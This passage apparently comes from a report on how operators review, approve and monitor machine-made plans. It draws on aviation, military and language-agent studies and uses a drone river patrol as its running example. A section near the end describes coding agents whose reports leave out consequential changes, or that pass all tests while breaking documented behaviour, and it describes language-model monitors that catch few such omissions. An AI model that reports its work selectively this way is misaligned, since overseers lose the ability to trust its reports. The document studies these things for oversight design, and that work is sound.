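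Smith, McCoy and colleagues say in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The groups were too small to support that claim, since chance alone would produce a gap of four to one about three times in ten. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* adds 27 airline dispatchers to the 30 pilots and also reports that an early recommendation can lead people to a poor decision.

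Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with three and five in the other groups. Several of them drew a western route, which was the better choice, but rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route, apparently without considering how uncertain the forecast was along that route. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

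On an easier problem, drawing a route changed what pilots noticed. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer accepted one that passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose that route, and six stayed farther away. To draw a route, they had to zoom in and choose where to turn beside the storm, which made them wonder whether the storm might move. Most of the others looked at a finished line on a national map and decided that it was fine. The researchers hadn't foreseen this difference and admitted that they had neglected the uncertainty about the storm much as the pilots had.

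Drawing also had drawbacks. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes turned into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group hadn't looked at the wind. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The computer was better at searching many routes, but drawing made pilots look harder at the risky parts.

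### Approving a bad specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can judge the rules that a machine will follow. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. Each set of rules governed a team of simulated agents playing capture the flag. The 62 participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, a plan could obey them and still lose, or no plan could obey them.

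Participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but approving everything would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were good. They were usually right about good specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

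An operator could make the same mistake with the river order by asking only whether aircraft with these settings could watch the river until 0600. They could if they refuelled in turns, but the same settings also allow all four to refuel at once, leaving the river unwatched. A more useful question is whether the aircraft could obey every line on the screen and still fail.

The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. They were only very slightly more confident when they were right, and the 13 who were familiar with formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity was associated with higher scores, so experience may help, although nobody in the study had practised this particular task.

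Another experiment suggests that better structure can help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) tested 20 people with a technical background on rules for a robot arm that sorts blocks. They answered 65.0% of questions correctly when the rules were in standard temporal logic and 86.3% when a hierarchical version split them into levels. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly, so both figures are probably higher than most operators would achieve. The questions tested whether people understood the rules, but to catch an error an operator must also notice that they are the wrong rules.

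### Reviewing a language agent's plan

The closest experiment to approving a machine's plan is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with a language agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check each action during execution, do both or do neither.

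The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The first figure in each cell is for those who also could not intervene during execution, and the second is for those who could.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89%, 80% | 0%, 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79%, 89% | 78%, 72% |
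| Television repair | Flawed | 90%, 97% | 44%, 42% |
| Changing an alarm | Good | 94%, 97% | 95%, 89% |
| Return flights | Good | 87%, 84% | 98%, 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81%, 81% | 6%, 23% |

On average, about 13% of these participants distrusted a flawed plan, and about the same percentage distrusted a good one. The fraction in the earlier formula for evidence is therefore 1, which means their distrust gave no information about whether a plan was flawed. This measure is a little harsh, because the flawed credit card plan usually produced the right result anyway, so trusting it wasn't foolish.

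A clearer case is the currency plan, which put two trades into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. A tutorial had explained this limit, but at least 80% of participants trusted the plan. Both trades were on the screen, which probably made the plan look complete.

Letting people edit the plans helped very little. On a five-point scale, the currency plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.3, but the three good plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People who could edit plans and intervene during execution got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could do neither, a difference that was not statistically significant. Involvement also made the work more demanding.

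The only money participants had at stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make people better reviewers, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

Some work from 2026 focused on better tools for reviewing and changing plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at an industrial research lab tried a planner that draws each plan as a graph. They could select a few steps and ask a language model to rewrite only those. The study was about effort, success and how people choose to revise a plan. The participants used language models daily, didn't trust them much and said they usually checked the output, so they were probably more careful than most.

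*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a coding agent's plan as a series of editable cards before the agent starts work. In the demonstration, a user reviewing a plan to train an image classifier added an instruction to save progress every ten rounds. The design is sensible, but the paper reports no controlled user study, so there is no evidence yet that the cards help people catch more errors.

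### Rare errors and routine approval

Suppose an operator reviews 20 plans a night and one is wrong. If the operator approves them all without reading, 19 of the approvals will be right, and the operator may not hear about the error until much later. Each approval that causes no apparent trouble makes it seem more reasonable to approve the next plan quickly. In one of the Australian vehicle experiments, participants with the fuller display caught a smaller share of bad recommendations when the software was more reliable.

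Approval rates alone can't show whether operators are reading the plans. If 5% of plans are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 95%, and one who never looked would approve 100%. A 97% approval rate could come from an excellent operator who wrongly approves a few plans or a careless one who occasionally objects to something harmless. To tell them apart, someone has to know which plans were wrong.

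Volume makes careful review harder. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* estimates that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read the Claude output they receive in a week (168 hours). The post also quotes an engineer who compares agents to children demanding help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. A drone station would have this problem if it used the same approval box for a new camera angle and a flight over the village.

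### The Air Force's machine-made plans

In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, software and military staff generated possible plans for achieving a commander's aim (courses of action). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all its plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check whether the plans were viable.

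According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need nearly 17 hours to check one company's output. The Air Force described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. In that case, fixing the software would evidently have been a better use of time than asking people to find the invalid 30%.

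The third experiment involved American, British and Canadian operators and tools from seven teams. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people produced. People took about 19 minutes to produce theirs.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Air Force evaluated its own programme's plans. Neither account names an outside judge or explains what made a plan viable. The figures also don't show how often a viable plan differed from what the commander wanted. The simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced problems such as airfield closures by hand. The software that misled Layton's pilots failed because it treated a weather forecast as certain, so a good score without realistic weather provides little information about that kind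 of error.

Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it makes review harder in one respect, because a reviewer who sees three bad plans in a hundred has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. The reviewers may also come from the same staff whose own plans were viable less than half the time. Recognising a bad plan is often easier than writing a good one, but the Air Force hasn't published a catch rate for its operators. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust, though someone still has to find the other 20%.

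### The letter R

Pilots also review the routes they enter in a flight computer. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, flew into a mountain partly because its pilots had not reviewed their route carefully. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), Colombia's official investigation, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the aircraft's recorders.

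At about 21:35, the controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, another beacon along the route. The captain read this back as "cleared direct to Cali", though the controller hadn't said "direct", and asked whether it was all correct. The controller said yes. The captain then entered a direct route to Cali in the flight computer.

When a crew selected a direct route, the Boeing 757's flight management computer removed all the points in between from the display. In the 1995 accident, the crew therefore lost Tulua from the screen while they still had to report passing it. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* quotes the investigation's contributing factors, which include the computer's removal of these points.

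A minute later, the controller offered them a runway they could approach without first flying past the airport. They accepted, though they now had to descend quickly. They asked to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near that runway. The chart gave Rozo's code as "R", so the crew selected "R" in the flight computer. In the computer's database, "R" meant Romeo, which was about 150 nautical miles from Rozo, according to US Deadly Events' *1995 — Dec 20, American Air 965 crash, incorrect approach vector, Buga, Colombia*.

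The crew executed the change without adequately checking where it led. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. It then turned right, but by then it was well off its route and among mountains. At 21:40:40 the captain was still trying to find Tulua. The ground warning sounded 35 seconds later, and the recording ended 13 seconds after that.

Reading "R" back from the computer would not have exposed the error, because the letter matched the chart. The beacon's full name, its distance or a line on the map turning east would each have let the crew catch the error, if they had looked. "Bridge 3" in the river order could cause a similar error if the commander's map and the planner's database number the bridges differently. The words on the preview would match the order, but the aircraft would go to another bridge. The station should therefore show the bridge's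 position and its distance from the village, and warn the operator if a correction to the order moves the patrol a long way.

### Predicting the plan first

Making operators commit to an answer before they see a proposal is one way to reduce its influence. For the river order, the station could ask the operator to roughly outline the stretch to watch and enter the time the aircraft should leave, including the time zone. It could then overlay the machine's plan on the drawing. A commander who had outlined the upstream stretch would immediately see that a patrol on the north bank didn't match.

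Layton and colleagues' results give some support to this method, since the pilots who drew their own routes were more alert to the storms. But those pilots never had a computer's route to compare with their own, so the experiment didn't test the whole procedure. Leaving out the machine's plan would probably be a mistake, because the pilots who drew their own routes sometimes wasted fuel, and people in the Australian experiments made slower and less accurate decisions without a recommendation.

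A prediction also gives the station something exact to compare with the plan, because a line drawn around the village specifies a distance that "keep clear" leaves open. But operators can't predict what they haven't thought of. A commander who forgot about boats when giving the order may well forget them again, and almost nobody would draw a lost-link route without a prompt.

### Highlighting differences from the order

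Software can point out the parts of a plan that didn't come from the order. Yang and Wang's tracing program, for example, could highlight "500 metres" on the river preview. The station could also compare the plan with the previous night's. If the aircraft watched the upstream stretch that night and the new plan sends them to the north bank, the map should show the operator both areas.

Operators may read only the highlighted lines. The tracing program would leave "0600 local" unmarked, so highlighting could draw attention away from the time zone. Highlighting every default as well would be a simple precaution, but the screen stops being useful if most of it is yellow.

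Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is right, instead of showing one and asking whether it is right. They didn't test this, but it should help with the tendency to approve whatever is on the screen. The station could show two small maps, one for each stretch of river, with neither preselected, so that the operator can't approve the plan without comparing them. They also suggest showing examples of what a specification would produce. One example could be a night when all four aircraft refuel together.

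### An independent second check

A second reviewer adds little if both people see the same screen and share the same assumptions. Both pilots on the Cali flight were experienced, but they used the same chart, where "R" meant Rozo. The captain had flown to Cali 13 times and the first officer never had, which may have made it harder for the first officer to challenge him.

On the river, the second reviewer should receive the commander's order without the machine's plan or the first operator's approval. The reviewer could fill in the stretch, the end time and the objects to report, and software could then compare the two sets of answers with the plan. If the reviewer enters 0600 UTC, the comparison reveals an ambiguity, even if neither person would have noticed it on the preview. This check takes a second person a minute or two, so it makes most sense for orders with serious consequences, such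 as flights near the village.

A program can catch some errors every time, such as the gap at 0200 or a route that crosses the village, but it needs a correct rule to check against. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of mistakes that people make with temporal logic, points out that if users misunderstand a rule they have written, the tool will apply it anyway. If the north bank is the wrong place to watch, a program with the rule "watch the north bank until 0600" would still approve a plan to patrol it. Separate programs that each interpret the original order would be more useful for catching this kind of error.

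### Planting errors

The station could occasionally show the operator a plan with a deliberate mistake and record whether the operator refuses it. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors make mistakes more common, which gives operators a reason to keep looking. They also make it possible to measure how often operators catch mistakes, which can't be determined from an approval rate.

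There is little direct evidence that training operators to look for failures would make them better at reviewing drone plans. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that practice at building rules may not be enough, and they propose learning from professions such as auditing, where people look for violations. Ordinary work rewards operators for getting the aircraft into the air, so a training session could instead reward them for finding a way the river plan could obey all its settings and still let supplies through.

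Planted errors carry risks, so the station must never send the faulty plan to the aircraft, and it should tell the operator about the error as soon as the operator decides on the plan. Planting errors would be safest in practice orders or during quiet periods, because an operator with trucks approaching the bridge shouldn't lose time to a test. The errors should also vary. Operators who learn to look for the wrong bank may still not notice that boats are missing from a plan, so some of the planted errors should be omissions.

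## When the machine changes an approved plan

Suppose the operator corrects every error in the river preview and approves the plan at 2300. By 0300 the aircraft may be doing something the operator never saw, because the preview showed only what the software predicted.

Some events force a change to the approved plan. A headwind can leave an aircraft without enough fuel for its patrol, an engine can fail, or the radio link can drop and send the aircraft home on its lost-link route. Other changes are optional. A planner that keeps searching during the mission may find a faster route at 0130, even though nothing has gone wrong. The aircraft can keep flying the approved plan while the operator considers an optional change, but after an engine failure it may not be safe to wait for the operator's decision.

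The software that carries out the plan may also follow it poorly, as when the simulated drones reached their positions and then failed to land. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, found a similar weakness in language agents that use websites. Three small models planned tasks such as finding a shop's opening hours, then carried out the plans click by click. Mistakes in carrying out the steps limited the agents' performance more than mistakes in the plans did.

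Letting an agent revise its plan one time substantially improved its success, but the revised plans looked less like the ones human experts had written. The share of the experts' steps with an exact match in the agent's plan fell from 61% to 56% for plans in plain language, and from 68% to 59% for plans in a formal planning language. Some of the missing steps may have been ones the agent had already completed. Even so, a change can evidently improve the result while making the plan less like what a person would expect.

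### What the operator approved

Whether the machine needs permission to change the plan depends on what the operator approved, and an "Approve" button doesn't make that clear. The river preview shows routes and timings, limits such as 500 metres from the village, and an intended outcome (nobody drives south unreported before 0600). The operator could reasonably think the button covers any of these.

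| What the operator approved | What the aircraft may change alone | What happens if Aircraft 2 breaks down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and timings | Only small corrections, such as for wind | Its patrol stops until the operator approves a new plan | Harmless changes have to wait |
| A set of limits | Anything within the limits | Another aircraft takes over and stays 500 metres from the village | The aircraft may ignore a wish that nobody stated as a limit |
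| An outcome | Routes, timings and perhaps the limits | Another aircraft takes over by the fastest route, even over the village | The machine decides what to sacrifice |

Approving limits suits the river order best, because it lets the aircraft respond to a breakdown without allowing them to fly over houses. But the limits have to include everything the operator liked about the preview. An operator may approve a plan because its timeline shows no gaps in coverage. If "at least one aircraft over the river at all times" isn't among the limits, the planner can create a gap an hour later without breaking any of them.

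Approving an outcome requires a policy, in Miller's sense of a ranking of what matters most. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) tested a planner whose priorities operators could change during a simulated mission. When operators could choose only one goal at a time, they did better on individual goals such as finding new targets, but there were also some violations of the rules of engagement, such as destroying a target without permission. Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could select several goals at once.

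An approval is also an order, so the machine can misread it. The operator may mean "fly these lines", while the software treats the approval as permission to reach the same result in any way. A more explicit button label would help, such as "Approve limits: aircraft may swap shifts and change routes within them".

People who had no part in approving a plan may also be relying on it. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, gives the example of a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas. A friend there hears about the stopover and arranges to meet the traveller at the airport. If a cheaper flight appears, a planner that considers only the traveller's destination will switch to it, and the meeting will be lost. Similarly, a ground patrol may have chosen to cross the river at 0330 because the plan had an aircraft overhead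 then. The operator should therefore be able to mark the parts of a plan that others depend on.

### Counting the differences between plans

One way to limit surprises is to keep the new plan close to the old one. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared planning again from scratch with repairing the existing plan when it no longer fits the circumstances. The repair method preserved more of the original plan and could also produce a new one more efficiently.

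They measured stability by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

difference = (actions in the old plan but not the new) + (actions in the new plan but not the old)

A low score means a stable plan. One argument for stability is that it reduces the mental effort of following the plan. An operator at 0300 would rather check three changes than read a whole new preview.

This count can mislead, as the river order shows. Suppose the aircraft refuel in turns, and the approved plan sends Aircraft 2 back to the river at 0300 and Aircraft 4 at 0400. At 0250, Aircraft 2 fails its pre-flight check and needs an hour of repairs, so the planner swaps the two shifts. But Aircraft 4 is at a second landing site on the far side of the village and would arrive late if it flew around the village. The component that repairs plans during the mission never received the 500-metre limit,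 so it sends Aircraft 4 straight over the village.

| Approved plan | New plan | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 flies the 0300 patrol | Aircraft 4 flies the 0300 patrol | 2 |
| Aircraft 4 flies the 0400 patrol | Aircraft 2 flies the 0400 patrol | 2 |
| Aircraft 4 goes round the village to the river | Aircraft 4 crosses the village to the river | 2 |

The difference is 6. If the approved plan had 40 actions left, 37 of them are still in place, so the new plan looks very stable. Delaying each aircraft's next refuelling by one minute would score 8, because it removes four timed actions and adds four new ones. If the operator had to confirm only changes scoring more than 6, they would be asked about the refuelling times but not about the flight over the village.

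The score also depends on how a designer writes the actions. If the plan lists only "Aircraft 4 flies to the river", without a route, the new transit adds nothing and the total falls to 4. If the actions also leave out times, the swap changes only their order and the total is zero. Talamadupula and colleagues point out the flaw that reversing the order of two actions adds nothing to the score.

They also suggest comparing causal links, which connect an action to a later one it makes possible. In the approved plan, the arrival of Aircraft 2 at 0300 lets Aircraft 1 leave to refuel. In the new plan, the arrival of Aircraft 4 does this instead, so comparing the links would reveal the swap. It would still not reveal that Aircraft 4 crosses the village, because no later action depends on that.

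They prefer to have the planner keep commitments, such as the meeting in Las Vegas, rather than preserve the old plan for its own sake. Each commitment becomes a goal with a reward for keeping it, a penalty for breaking it, or both, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward after subtracting penalties and the cost of its actions. These goals are optional because events can make some commitments impossible to keep.

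This works for a promised arrival time but is a poor way to handle the village. If crossing the village carries a penalty of 1,000, the planner will cross whenever the expected gain exceeds 1,000. The penalties are also hard to choose. In one set of tests, Talamadupula and colleagues gave dropping an old action the same penalty as missing one of the mission's goals, and they acknowledge that the results are sensitive to such values. The 500-metre distance should be a fixed limit unless the commander says otherwise.

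Comparing the consequences of the two plans would be more useful to an operator. The software could regenerate the river preview after every change and list the approved lines that are no longer true. After the swap, it would list only line 6, "Routes stay 500 metres from the village". That is also a small count, but the operator can see what has changed.

### When to ask again

Designers have four basic rules to choose from, and each needs something different when the radio link fails.

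| Rule | What it requires in normal conditions | What it requires when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every change | An operator who is always free to answer | A safe way to wait, or an approved plan that is still possible |
| Confirm only changes that break a limit | Every important limit in a form the software can check | A copy of the limits on each aircraft, and a fallback that obeys them |
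| Approve branches in advance | Time before take-off to review likely events | Aircraft that can tell which branch applies |
| Change first and report afterwards | Changes that do little harm if they are wrong | A stored record that reaches the operator later |

Confirming every change gives the operator the most control, but only while the operator can answer. If the link drops just before Aircraft 2 fails its check, nobody can approve a replacement, and the river may go unwatched. Even with a working link, permission can arrive too late to help much. If going round the village adds six minutes and the operator takes four minutes to approve the direct route, waiting on the ground for permission saves only two minutes, so Aircraft 4 might as well go round.

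The second rule would let the aircraft swap shifts without asking, but would stop Aircraft 4 from crossing the village. It works only if every component that can change a route, including the one that repairs plans, has the limits. It also fails if no plan obeys all the limits. If an aircraft can reach home only by crossing the village, somebody has to write an alternative instruction, such as landing in a field, before the link fails.

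Branches are instructions of this kind. The operator might approve "If Aircraft 2 can't fly, Aircraft 4 takes its shift and goes round the village, even if it arrives late". That way, the commander decides before take-off whether a gap in coverage is worse than a flight over houses. Deciding in advance suits the Orchestrator guidance, which requires vehicles to keep working when the link is intermittent.

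Nobody can approve a branch for every situation, though. Four aircraft that can each work or fail give 16 combinations, and a possible strong headwind and a possible lost link raise that to 64. Most of these are unlikely, so it makes sense to write branches only for common events and for those that could do serious harm. The aircraft also have to select the same branch. If Aircraft 4 gets no signal from Aircraft 2, it can't distinguish a breakdown from a radio fault, and two aircraft may take the same shift while another shift goes unfilled.

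Reporting afterwards is enough for changes such as swapping two shifts within the limits. It would be reckless in the village case, because a report can't undo the flight. An operator waiting for a report may see an aircraft turn the wrong way on the map, but by then the change has begun. Late reports can also mislead people. During a long radio failure, the commander will keep making decisions from a preview that is hours old, so the station should mark each part with the time its information was last confirmed.

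A sensible design would combine the rules. The aircraft could swap shifts and report the swap, follow an approved branch of the plan after a breakdown or lost link, and ask before breaking any other limit. Requests for optional improvements can wait until the operator is free, and the station can group several into one.

### Prompts every 30 seconds

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested what happens when a planner keeps offering new plans. Participants directed a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. When the planner found a schedule it rated higher than the current one, a button turned green and an alert sounded. Participants could then compare the two schedules and accept, reject or try to change the new one.

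*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that rapid replanning could raise operators' workload and make the whole team of vehicles perform worse. In the first experiment, the planner prompted operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants who went along with the planner's requests performed better and had less work than those who ignored them.

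Participants decided for themselves how far to cooperate with the planner, and those with video game experience tended to cooperate more, so skill may explain some of the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that operators should accept whatever a planner offers. Clare also reports that about 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", which describes a misreading of the operator's intent. Perhaps some of those who ignored the planner had a good reason.

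In the second experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the prompts were initially set to appear every 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when the initial setting was 45 seconds. The initial setting did not significantly affect how much of the area they covered. Operators could have slowed the 30-second prompts immediately, but 12 of the 29 never touched the dial on that mission, and those who did tended to choose settings near the initial one. A designer's default can therefore affect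 the mission even when operators can change it.

The starting interval didn't significantly change how often operators opened the comparison screen or how busy they were. The frequent alerts may have done harm by interrupting operators, but the experiment didn't test this. If they did, an alert does some harm even when the operator ignores it, and c in the break-even rule should include that harm.

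The simulation already divided changes into those that needed approval and those that didn't. Operators approved a list of tasks, which the vehicles divided among themselves and could swap without further approval. Operators had to approve every weapon launch. If the link to the operator failed, the vehicles could continue with the last approved list. Under this design, Aircraft 2's tasks would pass to Aircraft 4 automatically, which is helpful as long as Aircraft 4 checks its new route against the limit around the village.

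A whole night of frequent prompts would be far more tiring than these short missions. From 2300 to 0600, a prompt every 30 seconds adds up to 840 prompts. At ten seconds each, the operator would spend two hours and 20 minutes answering them. The experiments show that asking more often can make the mission go worse. They measured how well the missions went, not how often operators refused a bad plan, so they don't show whether frequent confirmation catches more misreadings.

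### How closely language agents follow a plan

A drone station may use a language model to carry out or revise a plan. Most recent evidence about how such models treat plans comes from software work, where mistakes are usually easier to reverse and no aircraft has to be kept flying. So the evidence is only a rough guide to how they would treat plans for aircraft.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the result. The researchers tested four models with this plan, with no plan and with six variations, such as removing a phase or changing the order. They scored how well each run followed its plan:

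compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that wrote its test before looking at the code, but otherwise followed the plan, would score 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.91 overall. Fox and colleagues' count would be the same as for an agent that followed the plan exactly, because all four phases are present.

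Devstral-small usually completed the standard plan's phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. When a revised plan put the code change before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average, although that comparison used only 31 bugs.

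Departing from the plan wasn't always a mistake. All four models fixed fewer bugs overall without a plan, but each fixed some that it had failed to fix with one. In some of those cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to satisfy it. Repeating the standard plan to the models every five steps raised success for all four. Newer models have since overtaken these four, but reminders take little enough effort to be worth trying. A drone controller could likewise reread the approved limits before each change of route.

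In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested whether the words of a plan change what an agent does. They chose situations in which an agent could usefully look up either of two records first, then gave it a plan that put record A first, a plan that put record B first, or no plan. On retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first 91% of the time when the plan put A first, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put B first.

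The agent was following the plan, since replacing the A-first plan with the B-first plan changed the result by 91 percentage points. Removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6 points because the agent would usually have started with A anyway. Someone who ran only the removal test might wrongly conclude that the agent hardly used the plan. A designer who wants to know whether the aircraft use the approved plan should therefore try a different one in a simulator. For example, if the approved plan starts the patrol at the bridge, the test plan could start it at the weir.

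Without a plan, an agent's choice can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In another sample of retail tasks, Luna chose the first record in a customer's account 97% of the time when it had no plan. When the researchers reversed the list, putting that record last, Luna never chose it. With a plan, it followed the stated priority whichever way the list was ordered. If the river plan doesn't give the order in which to check three crossing points, the agent could check them in the order someone typed them into a database.

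Following the plan had little clear effect on whether the agents finished the job. Across 1,080 complete runs, the success rate with a plan ranged from 19 percentage points lower than without one to 8 points higher, depending on the model and type of task. On the retail and airline tasks, the differences were small enough to be chance. These plans changed one early choice, while Liu and colleagues' plans covered a whole job. The two studies are compatible, since an agent may follow a clear instruction about its next step and still depart from a long plan.

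### What agents leave out of their reports

Letting a machine change a plan and report afterwards works only if the report includes the changes that matter. A report that the aircraft "watched the river until 0600" could leave out a 40-minute gap when the only available aircraft had a broken camera. If no trucks were reported, the commander would then take that as evidence that none had passed.

A separate monitor can look for what the agent left out, but this is difficult. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as monitors of coding agents. In one test, the models read records of real coding sessions up to the point where a user complained, and the complaint showed which decision they should have raised. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for identifying that decision. Organising the record into linked groups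 of evidence raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best was still only 0.52.

In another experiment, the researchers changed what a program did in ways that contradicted its documentation but still passed all its existing tests. For example, a program that should have accepted only exact answers might accept ones with a similar meaning. An agent that made such a change could truthfully report that every test had passed. Similarly, a report that all four aircraft returned safely, with no gaps in coverage, could be accurate even if one had crossed the village.

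For the river mission, ordinary software should therefore list the changes by comparing the flight logs with the approved plan and its limits. It can record that Aircraft 4 replaced Aircraft 2 at 0300 and passed within 500 metres of the village at 0254, even if a language model would have left these out. A language model could still write a readable summary, as long as it can't delete anything from the list.

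## Reading intent from the way robots move

After launch, the operator can also judge how the machine read the order by watching what the aircraft do. If the commander meant the upstream stretch and an aircraft turns east at Bridge 3, something has gone wrong, however good the preview looked.

### Predictable and legible motion

A robot can move in ways that make its goal easier or harder to guess. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

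Making a robot's movement predictable can conflict with making its intent clear. If a robot reaches straight for one of two bottles standing side by side, its movement is predictable, but for much of the reach it could be heading for either. If its hand first swings out to the right, the movement looks odd but makes it clear that the robot is reaching for the bottle on the right.

Legible motion is useful even after an operator has approved a preview, because the operator knows only the goal they meant. If the machine has misread the order and the intended and mistaken routes start the same way, an aircraft that moves predictably will match the operator's expectations until the routes split. Legible motion towards the wrong stretch would reveal the mistake sooner. It would also help people who never saw the preview, such as a ground patrol.

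### Scoring a path

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score a path by how early it gives away the goal:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's true goal. P(G* | path up to t) is the probability an observer would assign to that goal after watching the robot up to time t. The function f(t) weights each moment. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the trip's duration, so the earliest moments count most. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

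To estimate the probability, they assume that observers expect robots to avoid needless detours. For each candidate goal,

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The extra cost is how much more the whole trip would cost than the best route if the robot continued to that goal from its present position. Researchers still use this score. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example, applies it with path length as the cost.

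Suppose an aircraft is flying to the upstream stretch, and the only other possible destination is the north bank east of the bridge. The flight takes 12 minutes, and the shortest route to either destination passes over Bridge 3 eight minutes into the flight. A more legible route bends west early. Halfway along it, continuing to the upstream stretch would make the whole trip 0.2 km longer than the shortest route there, while turning back to the north bank would make it 2.4 km longer than the shortest route there. If the observer first thought the two destinations equally likely, and each extra kilometre makes a destination less likely by a factor of e, the odds are now exp(2.4 − 0.2), or about 9 to 1, in favour of the upstream stretch, which is a probability of 90%.

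The other probabilities in this table are invented, except that the direct route must stay at 50% until the bridge.

| Time | Weight (T − t) | Direct route | Route that bends west early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 9 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 minutes | 6 | 50% | 90% |
| 9 minutes | 3 | 90% | 98% |
| Score | | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Bending the route doesn't always help. If three sectors lie in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, because any bend would point towards a neighbour. Exaggerated motion can also take a robot closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. If the village lay west of the route, a planner that maximised legibility could break the 500-metre limit.

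### Tests with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea online with 432 people. They showed videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each heading for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for correct answers given sooner. They averaged 6.75 points on legible paths and 5.73 on predictable ones, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

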